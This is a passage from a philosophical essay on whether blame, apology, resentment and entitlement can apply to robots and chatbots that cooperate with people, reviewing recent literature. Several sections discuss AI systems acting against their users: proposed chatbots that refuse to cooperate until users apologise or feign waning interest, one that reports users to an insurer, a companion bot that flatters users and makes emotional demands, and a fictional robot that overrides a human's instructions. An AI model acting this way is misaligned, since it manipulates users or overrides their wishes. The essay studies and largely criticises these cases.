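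Anyone who proposes a broader notion would also have to say which of the old inferences still hold. When people started to say that steamships sailed, they no longer inferred that a ship that sails will stop when the wind drops. If Anita is entitled to an explanation in a broader sense, Arnold should presumably still expect her to ask for one and have a decent answer ready. But it may no longer follow that he wronged her, or that he would still have something to be sorry for if someone wiped the hike from her memory. In that case his sister would be right that Anita was entitled to an explanation, but Arnold could fairly reply that his sister would have meant something different by "entitled" if he had left her on the mountain instead of Anita.

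## Whether blame needs a target to which something matters

If Arnold had left his sister on the mountain, she would have been cold, then frightened, then furious. Robot Anita was none of these things. Many philosophers think that this ruins Löhr's argument, because blame, apology and entitlement make sense only between parties to whom something matters. They have quite different reasons for thinking so:

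- *Sanctions.* Blame costs people something, such as their reputation, but a robot has nothing to lose.
- *Quality of will.* People resent ill will or indifference, but a robot has no attitude of either kind towards anybody.
- *Moral agency.* Only someone who can recognise right and wrong can have duties, and a robot can't.

One of these can hold without the others. A scolding upsets a dog, and a dog is plainly fond of some people, but nobody thinks it has moral duties. So answering one objection may not answer the others, and each objection casts doubt on the use of different words.

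### Whether a speaker needs something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that something can make assertions only if the agents it deals with can sanction it. As Williams and Bayne set out the idea, it involves three conditions:

1. People keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

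Chatbots meet the first condition, since we can all notice when one keeps getting things wrong. Some may meet the second, because developers train them partly on people's judgements of their answers. Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the third. To show why the third condition matters, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when it gives a wrong reading. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It seems to meet the first two conditions, but it would be odd to say it asserts that the room is at twenty degrees. They suggest a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, before losing credibility could be bad for it.

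Their argument is about assertion, but it would also rule out many other speech acts. "You left without telling me" and "the measurement was wrong" are both assertions, so if robot Anita can't assert anything, she can't criticise Arnold or offer him an excuse.

The thermometer example doesn't quite show that a lack of interests is the problem. Suppose a snail moves the needle, gets less lettuce whenever people press the button, and gradually learns to leave the needle in the right place. Losing credibility is now bad for the snail, at least if going hungry makes a snail worse off, but the snail isn't asserting anything about the temperature either. Butlin and Viebahn can accept this, because they give only necessary conditions for assertion. The snail and the thermometer are also both unable to defend the reading or understand a challenge to it. That would explain our reaction to both, and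 Anita may not share this failing.

Williams and Bayne point out that losing credibility is not bad for a small child in any robust sense. We still correct a toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, and she learns from it. They therefore treat the third condition as separating full speakers from partial ones, rather than speakers from things that merely make noises.

### Whether a thwarted goal is bad for a robot

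Löhr could also try to meet the third condition. Suppose Anita's goal is to finish the house and she can't lift the roof beams alone. If Arnold stops working with her because she keeps insulting him, she won't reach her goal. A human builder in her position would have lost something, and perhaps she has too.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, addresses a similar worry about whether penalties can work on AI systems, given that they work on people by frightening, hurting and disappointing them. It answers that an agent is goal-oriented, meaning that it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. The paper says that AI systems "want" things only in this purely behaviourist sense. A penalty that gets in the way of an agent's goal could then presumably change what the agent does, whether or not the agent minds.

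But this answer is about what changes behaviour. If you put a chair in the way of a robot vacuum cleaner, it goes round, and nobody thinks you have made it worse off. Butlin and Viebahn need the loss to be *bad for* the speaker, which is a further claim about the speaker's interests.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, make that further claim for language agents, which are AI systems built around language models. They argue that such systems have wellbeing. On one theory they consider, a life goes well to the extent that the subject's desires are satisfied. This theory doesn't obviously require feelings. A novelist who wants people to read her books after she dies gets what she wants if they do, though she never feels pleased about it. If Anita really desires to finish the house, then on this theory Arnold's leaving is bad for her.

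It is unclear whether Anita desires the finished house or merely steers towards it. One reason to doubt that she desires it is that her owner could set her a new goal tomorrow, such as digging a pond, and the unfinished house would then be no loss to her. He could even make her life go perfectly by giving her the goal of whatever was going to happen anyway. People can sometimes adjust their own desires in this way, like the fox who decided that the grapes were sour, but we tend to think that the fox is still missing something. It is much harder to say what Anita would be missing. Lost cooperation might therefore count as a sanction on her, but only if her goals are desires and we accept a theory of wellbeing that many people reject.

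### Why people want to punish machines anyway

Many people seem to want to punish AI systems without having settled whether anything matters to those systems. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) review the research on this desire, which they think others have barely studied. They describe experiments by Lima and colleagues in which participants considered AI systems moderately responsible for the harm they caused and wanted to punish them. But the participants were mostly unwilling to let the systems have any assets or independence, which Lima and colleagues think punishment requires. Without them, there is nothing for a fine or imprisonment to take away.

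The participants also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence. They thought it could only reform the system, much as other feedback does. Ungless and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a computer program divided money unfairly. Its participants gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

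These results don't show that anyone can sanction a robot. Ungless and colleagues study how people see AI, whatever it is really like, and they worry about a "satisfaction gap" that leaves victims of harm dissatisfied because the law punishes the wrong party or punishes in a way that seems empty. If anything, the results suggest that ordinary people want to retaliate but feel the force of the sanctions objection once they stop to think and notice that there is nothing to punish.

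The participants still thought reform was possible, which is close to the role Löhr gives criticism. So the sanctions objection counts strongly against retributive punishment and against saying "it serves you right" to a robot, but much less against telling the robot what it did wrong.

### Whether there is any will to resent

Dina Babushkina's *Robots to Blame?* is about the attitudes behind the words. She wants to preserve rationally justifiable practices of blame as robots take over roles that only persons used to have. She argues that blaming robots doesn't satisfy the rational constraints on blame, or on related attitudes and practices such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. Comparing resentment with fear gives one way to reconstruct the argument:

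1. Fear presents something as dangerous. In the same way, resentment presents someone as having shown ill will or too little regard.
2. It is irrational to go on having such an attitude towards something that you know isn't like that.
3. A robot has no will towards anyone, good or ill.
4. So someone who knows what a robot is, and resents it all the same, is being irrational.

A person who fears a spider she knows to be harmless is irrational in this way, but she isn't doing anything wrong. Babushkina also holds that blaming robots is morally wrong in itself, and this needs a further premise. When we blame an innocent person, we wrong that person. If nobody can wrong a robot, blaming one must be wrong for some other reason. It might be that such blame damages a practice people depend on, or lets a responsible human escape blame. Swearing at a printer does neither, so the claim is more plausible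 for serious blame than for every angry remark.

In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho uses Strawson to argue that humans and robots don't always have the same moral reasons in the same situation. He imagines that Tom, who is seriously ill and in great pain, has decided after careful thought to end his life. In one version a robot stops him by force, and in the other a passer-by called Rachel does. Ho supposes that both are justified, but he finds it more awful for Tom if the robot does it. Tom may well resent Rachel for overriding him, and she can reply that she acted out of concern for him. If he resents the robot, his resentment has no target, because the robot didn't act from ill will, indifference or any similar attitude. Ho thinks Tom should direct his resentment at the people who deployed the robot.

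Ho takes a second example from the film *I, Robot*. A robot finds a detective, Spooner, and a young girl drowning, and can save only one of them. It calculates that he has a 45% chance of surviving and she has 11%, so it saves him, although he keeps telling it to save her. He has distrusted robots ever since. Ho thinks part of Spooner's frustration comes from knowing there is no one to be angry with. If a human rescuer had ignored him, she could have apologised and told him she had meant no disrespect, and he could have forgiven her.

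Spooner's complaint has more of a target than Ho allows, though. Spooner thinks the robot should have given a child's life more weight, and that an 11% chance was enough to try. The robot did weigh the two lives, and it may have weighed them badly. One can criticize how it weighed them without supposing that it despised anybody. It could also be excused if the water had distorted its measurement of the girl's chances. So even in Ho's example, the robot's decision can be criticized or excused, and only resentment lacks a target.

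One could also dispute that a robot has no will at all. Ho stipulates that his robots have no emotions, consciousness or sense of self, but it doesn't follow that they can't show regard or disregard. Suppose Anita could save Arnold an hour's walk by waiting two minutes, and she doesn't wait. If losing a minute sets each of them back equally, she gives his time less than a thirtieth of the weight she gives her own. If she treats him like this whenever they work together, then in a fairly natural sense she has little regard for him. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue on roughly these grounds that some AI systems show quality of will.

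Even so, a low weight is different from contempt. When a colleague never waits for you, it hurts partly because he has thought about you and decided that you don't count. If Anita's weighting is only a number that somebody set too low, Arnold has good reason to demand that she change it but less reason to feel insulted. The same seems to apply to gratitude. He can be glad that she waited, and tell her that she did well, without owing her the warmth he would owe a friend who stood in the rain for him.

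### When the robot does the blaming

Another of Ho's arguments, about robots that blame people, relies on T. M. Scanlon's account of blame. On this account, to blame someone is to take what he did as showing something about him that impairs your relationship with him, and to understand the relationship accordingly. Ho imagines Will and Lizzy arguing in a shopping mall about whether to buy some luxury. Kate, a passer-by, tells Will that he should listen to his wife. Kate is meddling, because the argument doesn't affect her relationship with either of them. But she may reasonably complain about the noise if they are loud enough to disturb everyone around them.

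Now suppose a robot on an errand for its owner complains about the noise. Ho thinks it is meddling even then, because it isn't a person and so the couple's behaviour doesn't disrespect it. On his view, robots and humans have no interpersonal relationship to impair, and a robot that blames a human is always meddling. He adds that other reasons may outweigh the reason against meddling, so it might still be right for a robot to blame someone.

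If Ho is right, Anita is meddling when she criticises Arnold for leaving *her*, which would be a strange result for Löhr. But Ho also allows that people can choose to establish relationships with robots, and compares this to adopting a child, where parent and child have reason to look after each other only once the parent has made the choice. He thinks robots differ from humans because they don't have such relationships by default. Löhr doesn't need them by default, because Arnold agreed to build a house with Anita and so isn't a stranger to her.

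Scanlon's account of blame may suit Löhr better than Strawson's. Scanlon holds that blame need not include any particular feeling and can consist in trusting someone less or no longer wanting to make plans with him. Löhr's household robot does something like this when she changes John's status and stops making him sandwiches. Ho could reply that a working arrangement isn't yet a relationship in Scanlon's sense, because human relationships consist partly in how the parties feel about and care for each other. That seems right about friendship, but it is less obvious about two people who lay bricks together and don't think about each other outside work.

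### Whether a robot can recognise right and wrong

Seumas Miller's objection in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* starts from what joint action requires. When two men lift a piano onto a truck, each intentionally lifts his end in order to get the piano onto the truck, believing that the other is lifting his. Neither could get it there alone, and both know all this. Two robots could also get the piano onto the truck, adjusting to each other's movements. But Miller thinks they would be serving a function somebody had programmed into them, rather than pursuing an end of their own. He calls what they do "joint doings", which are only analogous to joint actions.

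Miller also argues that existing robots can't recognise moral properties such as innocence, so they must rely on physical substitutes. A rule against killing innocent people might become a rule against firing at bipeds that carry no weapon or wear no uniform. Spies and terrorists can defeat such a rule by changing their clothes. He adds that robots don't care about anything, including themselves, so even a robot that never broke a moral rule would not be keeping it for moral reasons. He concludes that robots can't justify their actions to an authority, and that only the people who design, operate and own them are accountable.

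Miller restricted his argument to existing robots, and parts of it are already out of date. He thought that robots could do only specialised tasks governed by precise rules. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes agents based on language models that reason competently about a wide range of subjects and pursue complex tasks over long periods. Such an agent can discuss whether somebody is a civilian without a rule about uniforms, so it isn't limited to the kind of substitute that Miller described. People can still dispute whether it recognises innocence or just uses the word well.

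Löhr has a different reply, that his argument needs only proto-cooperation, like that of a tennis match with a robot. Miller's joint doings look very much like this, so the two may hardly disagree about what happens when Arnold and Anita carry a beam, but they disagree about what follows from it. Miller's theory is a bigger problem for Löhr here than Miller's remarks about robots are. On that theory, joint action doesn't bring moral status or moral duties with it, even between humans. The participants can succeed or fail, but that doesn't give them moral duties, since a car's brakes can succeed or fail too. If that is right, showing that Anita was capable of genuine joint action wouldn't establish any entitlements for her, and Löhr has to find another basis for them.

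It is also unclear how much moral insight the small duties of cooperation require. To see that she is walking too fast, Anita needs to know the pace she and Arnold agreed on, which isn't a moral property. But suppose they agreed that whoever was late would have to walk home alone, and Arnold is late because he has broken his ankle. Any decent partner would see that the agreement no longer matters. A robot that left on time would have kept to the terms and still failed him badly, and to avoid this it would have to understand that his injury mattered more. So Miller's objection leaves duties about salt and walking pace in place, but it suggests that a robot with no moral understanding would be an adequate partner only while nothing came up that mattered more than the agreement.

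### A lower standard for responsibility

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, thinks that objections like Miller's rest on too strict a standard. Strawson used the people we hold responsible as a guide to what responsibility is, and Gogoshin applies this method to how blame and praise actually work. We cannot observe other people's motives directly. We blame and praise people according to whether they reliably behave as others expect, and this cultivates the same reliable behaviour. A robot that could reliably keep to the moral rules of its surroundings would therefore be a responsible agent and a member of the moral community. If we required more than this, we would probably have to exclude many current members. For example, we hold people responsible even if they are considerate only because they worry about what the neighbours would think.

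Gogoshin accepts that blame works on humans through its sting, which a robot wouldn't feel. But the moral reason to act well exists apart from that sting. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house, then stays in a sports bar to watch the end of the match. His friend's resentment may teach him not to do it again, but breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out why he didn't come. The resentment only adds an unpleasant consequence to the reason he already had to keep his promise. A robot that kept its promises without any such training would lack the sensitivity to blame that people need in order to learn, but it would still be doing what the training is meant to teach. Gogoshin proposes other ways of holding to account members of the community who lack this sensitivity.

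This is a good argument against making the sting essential to responsibility, but it is less helpful about what to do when a robot goes wrong. We rarely have occasion to blame a reliable robot, and an unreliable one that can't answer criticism might just need repair. Reliability alone is also too easy a test, since the barrier at a level crossing is more reliable than most drivers. Löhr's cooperob has an advantage here, because it can discuss whether it broke a rule and whether the rule was a good one. Gogoshin also doesn't claim that behaving well is enough to earn the rights and privileges that members might be owed for being sentient or for being persons. So the argument supports the view that robots have duties much more than the view that they have claims on us.

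*Could a robot flirt?* (2022) relies even more heavily on how people respond. On its account, machines count as autonomous when members of the moral community adopt reactive attitudes in response to their actions, so there is no need to look for a will inside the machine. But people also get furious with parking machines, which aren't autonomous in any interesting sense. The account could count only *appropriate* reactions, but that brings back the question of what makes it appropriate to resent a machine. Ho makes a similar point when he reads Strawson's claim about reactive attitudes as normative. The fact that we can resent robots doesn't show that they are fit targets for resentment.

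### Persons who feel nothing

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar dispute the assumption behind most of these objections, that a being without feelings can't have claims of its own. They start from John Rawls's political conception of the person, on which people count as full members of society because they have two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, which is roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is roughly the ability to form, revise and act on a view about what is worth pursuing. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle have both, and would then be a source of valid claims in its own right.

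They don't think current systems have these powers, or that later ones will develop them on their own. Somebody would probably have to build them in on purpose. The system would also have to last, because Rawls thinks of people as exercising these powers over a whole life. A copy of a language model that ran for a few minutes could perhaps be sentient, but it could hardly be a person in this sense.

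The first power is quite close to what Löhr wants from a cooperob, which has to tell fair criticism from unfair and offer reasonable terms. The second is harder to imagine without feelings, because a conception of the good might seem useless to something for which nothing feels good or bad. But people pursue things they don't expect to enjoy. A man of eighty who plants an oak doesn't expect to enjoy its shade, and his reason for planting it doesn't seem to depend on how he feels that day.

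Being able to suffer isn't enough for the kind of standing Löhr is interested in, either. Sentience may give a pig a claim against cruelty, but it doesn't let the pig hold a farmer to an agreement. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark that nobody really disputes that pigs are sentient, and that this hasn't helped them much.

Still, *Artificial Persons* doesn't directly support the case for robot Anita. Rawls's conception is political. He designed it so that citizens who disagree about minds and souls could accept it, not to settle what Arnold owes his hiking partner. A cooperob might also negotiate sensibly about roof beams without having any view about what is worth pursuing in general. The paper weakens the general view that only beings with feelings can have claims, but it does so by considering a being whose capacities go considerably beyond those of Löhr's builder.

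### Taking the words one at a time

Whether a robot can be responsible depends on what kind of responsibility is meant. According to Gogoshin, Daniel Tigard applies David Shoemaker's account of responsibility to machines. The account distinguishes several kinds, including answerability, which depends on the judgements behind what someone does, and accountability, which depends on regard for others. A robot might then be answerable for the soup even if it had no regard for the person eating it.

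The same approach works for the words themselves. The table shows roughly which parts of each word's meaning still apply if a cooperob feels nothing but can give reasons and respond to them.

| Word | When the robot is at fault | When the person is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Stays | Stays |
| Excuse | Stays | Stays |
| Resentment | Probably goes, for want of ill will | Goes, because the robot can't feel it |
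| Remorse | Goes, though the robot may correct itself | Makes sense only if he wronged the robot |
| Punishment | Goes, unless thwarted goals are bad for the robot | Shrinks to refusing to help him |
| Apology | Keeps the admission and the promise, but not the pain | Complete only if he wronged the robot |
| Entitlement | The person may have a claim on the robot | The robot's claim on him is in doubt |

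Criticism and excuses apply most easily to robots because they are about what happened and what should have happened. Arnold can tell Anita that she used too much salt, and she can tell him that the scales were faulty, and neither remark is about anybody's feelings. Praise applies fairly easily for the same reason. Blame is a harder case because people use the word both for finding fault with someone and for resenting them. A robot seems a proper target for fault-finding but probably not for resentment.

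A robot could have the "machine guilt" proposed in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* without feeling remorse. Machine guilt is an internal state that prompts a robot to revise how it represents a situation after it has made a mistake. Human guilt can have a similar effect, as when a man who has hurt a friend's feelings sees the next such conversation differently. But human guilt, as the article describes it, also involves caring about having done wrong. The definition of machine guilt leaves this out, so even a spam filter could meet it.

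Apology is an intermediate case because it combines several things. *Chatbot apologies* raises the problem that a chatbot may have no first-person beliefs, because it uses the word "I" only as a result of training on text written by people. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. Before that, he had all the facts about the culprit except the one that would make him stop and deal with his own bag. An apology also requires knowing that one is the culprit oneself. But a robot could plausibly have something that serves the same purpose. If the kitchen log shows that unit 7 oversalted the soup, and the robot Anita checks her own scales because she is unit 7, she has made much the same discovery as Perry, even if she feels no embarrassment.

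The robot's own entitlements are the hardest case, partly because philosophers disagree about what claims are for. On the interest theory, which Joseph Raz defended, someone has a right if an aspect of his wellbeing is a good enough reason for others to have a duty. Anita's claim to know that Arnold is leaving then depends on whether anything can be good or bad for her. On the will theory, associated with H. L. A. Hart, the holder of a right controls the other party's duty, and can insist on it or release him from it. This theory has always had difficulty with babies, who have a great deal at stake but can't release anyone from a duty. A cooperob may have nothing at stake, but it could tell Arnold that he must wait for it or that he needn't, so it could probably exercise a claim if it had one. We would first have to explain why Arnold had a duty to it, and the usual explanation, that he would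 otherwise leave someone worse off, may not be available.

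## How this way of talking affects the people who use it

Arnold's sister may never decide whether the robot Anita can be entitled to anything, but she still has to choose how to talk to Anita. She may have good reasons to say "sorry" or "you should have told me", or to avoid saying such things, whether or not the words strictly apply to a robot.

### Whether apologising to a machine is beneath us

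One reason to avoid the words comes from self-respect. Kant thought that people have duties to themselves as well as to others, and that servility breaks one of them. Someone who makes himself a worm, he wrote, can't complain when people tread on him. Some philosophers now argue that people debase themselves in their dealings with chatbots. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have dignity, and self-respect requires them to act accordingly.
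2. Self-respect therefore forbids us to treat something that lacks the moral standing of an equal in the way we treat our equals. Someone who does so debases himself, even if he doesn't mean to.
3. Chatbots invite, lure or pressure people into treating them as equals, with beliefs, opinions and moral capacities, who can give advice and reasons of their own.
4. Current chatbots lack these capacities.
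5. So people who treat chatbots in this way offend against their own dignity.

The second step is too strong. A man who says "after you" to his reflection in a hotel lobby looks silly for a moment, but it would be harsh to say he has debased himself. Someone who says "please" to a chatbot out of habit also concedes nothing to it, and may just want to keep her manners.

The argument is more convincing about people who have no choice. Suppose a benefits office uses a chatbot that stops processing a claim if the claimant swears at it, and won't start again until she apologises. She thinks the chatbot is just a form with a voice, but her rent is due, so she says sorry. The apology is humiliating even though she doesn't mean it, and the people humiliating her are those who set the chatbot up to demand it.

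With a cooperob, the fourth step is at least partly false. Anita has her own reason for staying off the scaffold, and when Arnold takes it seriously, he treats her as what she is. Being right about scaffolding doesn't give her the moral standing of an equal, so someone could still say that Arnold demeans himself by apologising to her. But that objection assumes that an apology always treats the other party as an equal, which doesn't seem true. People apologise to a dog when they step on its paw, and nobody thinks less of them for it. The entitlements that Löhr gives to cooperobs also allow the owner to switch the robot off at night, which suggests that they don't make the robot an equal.

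The power to refuse makes the third step more worrying, though, because a tool can make someone grovel only if it can refuse. Löhr's household robot could do this, since it requires more than an apology from John the second time he pushes it.

### Chatbots that talk back

Löhr now thinks that designers should give chatbots this kind of leverage, for the user's good rather than the chatbot's. In *Prudential reasons for designing entitled chatbots*, Löhr and Dennis (2025) argue that a lifelong companion that only ever obeyed would be bad for us. They want chatbots with the standing to correct users when they say something false, criticise them when they break a promise or contradict themselves, demand respect, and refuse to go on cooperating.

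Some of the benefits are practical. If a user mentions that his film starts at eight, and the chatbot has seen on the cinema's website that it starts at half past seven, it should tell him. Correcting him also helps the rest of the conversation, because a statement that nobody challenges becomes part of the common ground, the set of things that each speaker may take for granted. A chatbot that lets mistakes pass will go on to give advice based on them.

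Other benefits concern the user's character. Löhr and Dennis imagine a Bayern Munich supporter who goes to every game but announces, after a loss to Real Madrid, that he is Madrid's biggest fan. A chatbot designed to please would congratulate him. They think it should point out the inconsistency, because people are better off when somebody calls out the lies they tell themselves. In another example, Betty tells Albert to turn off his polka music or she will stop helping him paint the house. The music isn't slowing the work down, but her threat makes him take her interests into account.

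Recognition means more from someone discerning, such as a picky eater who praises your cooking, and praise from a chatbot that praises everything isn't worth having. Laitinen thinks that treating a robot fully as a person would be a mistake, but also holds that the rewarding experiences people get from a robot's responses need not be deceptive. A chess player could enjoy having a strong program rate her endgame highly without supposing that it admires her.

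These benefits mostly depend on the chatbot criticising well, not on its being entitled to criticise. The man with the cinema ticket would have been just as well off reading the website. Löhr and Dennis reply, in effect, that a machine that gives directions but can't make demands is more like Google Maps than a colleague. We take a colleague's objections seriously partly because she might stop working with us.

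That may be true of painting a house, but it works badly for beliefs. In one of their examples, a chatbot stops talking to a user who spreads too many falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat, until he convinces it that he sincerely takes them back. If he needs the chatbot to book a train, he has a good reason to say that the Earth is round but no new reason to believe it, so he would learn to sound sincere.

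Their definition of an entitlement has the same weakness. In the 2025 paper, they define it as whatever the other party has a motivating reason to accept, rather than what the holder has a right to demand all things considered. They add that such motives can become genuine reasons if the user morally ought to keep the robot cooperating. Without that addition, a chatbot would be entitled to anything it could make you want to give it, and so would a gangster. So the paper gives reasons to build chatbots that make demands, but it doesn't show that we would owe it to them to meet those demands.

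It also matters whose interests the demands serve. Löhr and Dennis describe a user who tells a chatbot he is going to the airport to meet his girlfriend. He has no girlfriend and is really going to the doctor, but he fears that the chatbot will tell his insurer, which will raise his premium. If he later admits the lie, the chatbot may believe him less in future. They use the example to show how a statement commits a speaker, but he seems quite right to lie, because a chatbot that demanded his honesty while reporting to his insurer would not be serving his interests.

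The chatbot's refusals matter only if its user badly wants to use it. Löhr and Dennis suggest that he might enjoy its company, or that the government might require him to use it. They also imagine a chatbot that is deliberately kept scarce, so that people have to compete for its attention, and that withdraws from users with weak wills. They say its lack of interest could be simulated. This might get people to brush their teeth, but trying to win back the feigned interest of a commercial product is fairly close to the behavior criticized in the self-respect argument.

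Löhr and Dennis did not test their argument on users, but some observations of an existing companion chatbot support part of it. For *Missing the human in AI* (2026), Monti, Grünloh and Worthington each used the free version of Replika, sold as "the AI companion who cares", for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal. One of them tried preposterous and dangerous ideas on it, and it agreed so vehemently that the researcher briefly wondered whether it was being sarcastic. It also claimed to have emotions. One bot often said that it missed its user, and once professed love. One journal includes the question "Am I the therapist of the bot or what??"

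Monti and colleagues conclude that such products risk dehumanising their users by drawing care and attention that the products can't return. They also cite a study of Reddit threads, which found that some users put their Replika's supposed needs before their own. Journals kept by three specialists can't show how common this is, and chatbots have changed a lot since 2023. But Replika evidently never challenged the researcher's ideas and still made emotional demands on its users. Criticism and neediness are separate features, so designers could make chatbots more critical and less needy.

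### When everything needs an apology

A robot might also change the practices it joins. In *Robot Rulez!?*, Störzinger and Poljansek (2022) distinguish loose social practices from rigid ones, and reject the view that taking part in a practice is simply following its rules. Checking in luggage at an airport is fairly rigid. Making up after a quarrel is very loose. One family does it over a cup of tea, another by teasing, and a long-married couple may only need to ask each other an ordinary household question.

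Building a robot that can manage this is technically hard, but *Robot Rulez!?* is also concerned with what happens to the practice of apologizing and forgiving. Suppose Anita restores John's status only when he says that he is sorry and won't do it again. He soon learns the formula. If his younger brother learns it too, and their parents find it convenient, a single apology procedure may replace the household's several ways of forgiving without anyone having decided that it should.

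Suppose instead that Anita can cope with looseness. She notices that John has quietly charged her battery, takes this as his way of making up, and lets the matter drop. Because it worked, he does the same next time. They have now added something to the family's practice, and Störzinger and Poljansek think this brings a different problem, because we would have to recognise robots as co-authors of our practices, or even as persons.

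The first of these is less alarming than the second. A dog that will only walk as far as the pond helps shape the family's walks, and the family can admit this without thinking the dog is a person. Recognition may also involve less than the word suggests. In *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, Brinck and Balkenius (2018) give what they call a deflationary account, on which recognition is acknowledging the other as an individual, and discuss how it shows in behaviour and why robots would benefit from it. Anita recognises John in this sense, to some extent, when she refuses him a sandwich but makes one for his brother.

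So rigidity is the more pressing worry, at least for now. It applies to Löhr's proposal in particular because a robot whose cooperation depends on an apology needs some test for whether it has received one, whereas a robot that merely fetched things would leave people to make up in their own way.

### Whose job it is to be sorry

In Löhr and Dennis's version of the sandwich story, the service robot is called Jane. The story would work just as well if the robot had a man's name, but many real assistants also have women's voices and do work that people associate with women.

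In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) follow the philosophers Michelle Ciurria and Kate Manne in objecting that Strawson's account of resentment assumes something close to an ideal society. In actual societies, reactive attitudes such as resentment often follow differences in power. For example, people resent a woman who doesn't smile at customers and believe she is morally at fault, but they wouldn't notice if a man did the same. If people bring these habits to robots, they will resent a robot with a woman's voice when it doesn't behave as they expect a woman to.

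Some of the experiments they cite support this. Mahmood and Huang found that men preferred apologetic voice assistants with feminine voices to those with masculine voices, and interrupted the assistants more often than women did. Jackson, Williams and Smith found that men liked male robots that rejected morally questionable commands but didn't like female robots that did the same. This is a problem for Löhr, who thinks the ability to say no justifies using this vocabulary for a robot, because a refusal from Jane might get her less respect than the same refusal from Kevin.

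The evidence is mixed, however. Stedtler and Leventi also cite a study by Bryant, Borenstein and Howard that found no correlation between people's trust in a robot and whether its gender matched the stereotype for its job.

They are at least as concerned about the people who work alongside robots. If a robot gets stuck, bystanders may assume that a woman nearby ought to help it, and blame her if she doesn't. A man who helps gets praise, which on Löhr's account presupposes that he did more than he had to. So people could use "blame" and "praise" as Löhr describes and coordinate smoothly, yet unfairly give the woman a duty that the man doesn't have.

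Babushkina sees blaming robots as a threat to our moral practices. Stedtler and Leventi partly agree, but they think it also exposes existing flaws in those practices. They want designers to make robots less like particular groups of people, and to be careful with robots that always apologise. They also see some promise in robots that challenge expectations, and mention an experiment by Winkle and colleagues in which a female-gendered robot responded to abuse with either a reasoned answer or an attack. A cooperob that rejected unfair criticism would fit this suggestion well. Most of these remedies concern the robot's voice, name and manner, so someone could accept them all and still say that robots refuse and apologise.

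### Whether the habit carries over to other people

Many people's first worry is that habits formed with robots will carry over to people. A child who gets used to shouting at a robot might start shouting at her friends. If she gets used to apologising to one, she might apologise more readily to her friends, or saying sorry might come to mean less to her. There is very little evidence for any of these effects.

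The most direct test is probably *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), by Alexis Hiniker and colleagues at the University of Washington. A talking character on a screen taught 22 children, aged between 5 and 10, to say "bungo" when they wanted it to speak faster. Most of them later tried the word on their parents, largely as a joke about acting like a robot. When a researcher spoke slowly to them, they rarely used it, and often waited politely for the end of the sentence. So the children carried the word over to people, but they seemed to adjust their use of it to the listener. The study was small and brief, and it tested a request to speak faster rather than an apology.

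Stedtler and Leventi rely on an experiment by Erel, Carsenti and Zuckerman (2022), which found that experiences with robots can affect how people deal with other people afterwards. Participants whom robots had excluded from an interaction were later more compliant with a human being, and chose to be physically closer to one, than participants whom robots had included. This carry-over effect is real, but it has nothing to do with habits of speech. It was also unexpected, since bad treatment by robots made people more accommodating to other people.

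A third finding, from work by Shin and Kim (2020) that Monti and colleagues cite, suggests that people who are more inclined to see machines as human are also more prone to dehumanise other people. This correlation doesn't show that talking to machines as partners makes people dehumanise others, though that would be a serious objection to Löhr's vocabulary if it were true. Monti and colleagues also report that lonely people are more likely than others to see machines as human, and loneliness might well make other people seem more distant too.

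The experiments in which a robot asked which computer it should destroy are also relevant, though in those the robot's way of talking, rather than people's own, seemed to affect their judgement.

None of these studies followed people who had worked for months with a machine that could criticise them and refuse to help. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) call for more research on the norms that govern relationships between people and AI. A useful experiment would give some teams a robot that demands an apology before it resumes work, and others a robot that resumes as soon as somebody fixes the problem, then record how team members apologise to one another.
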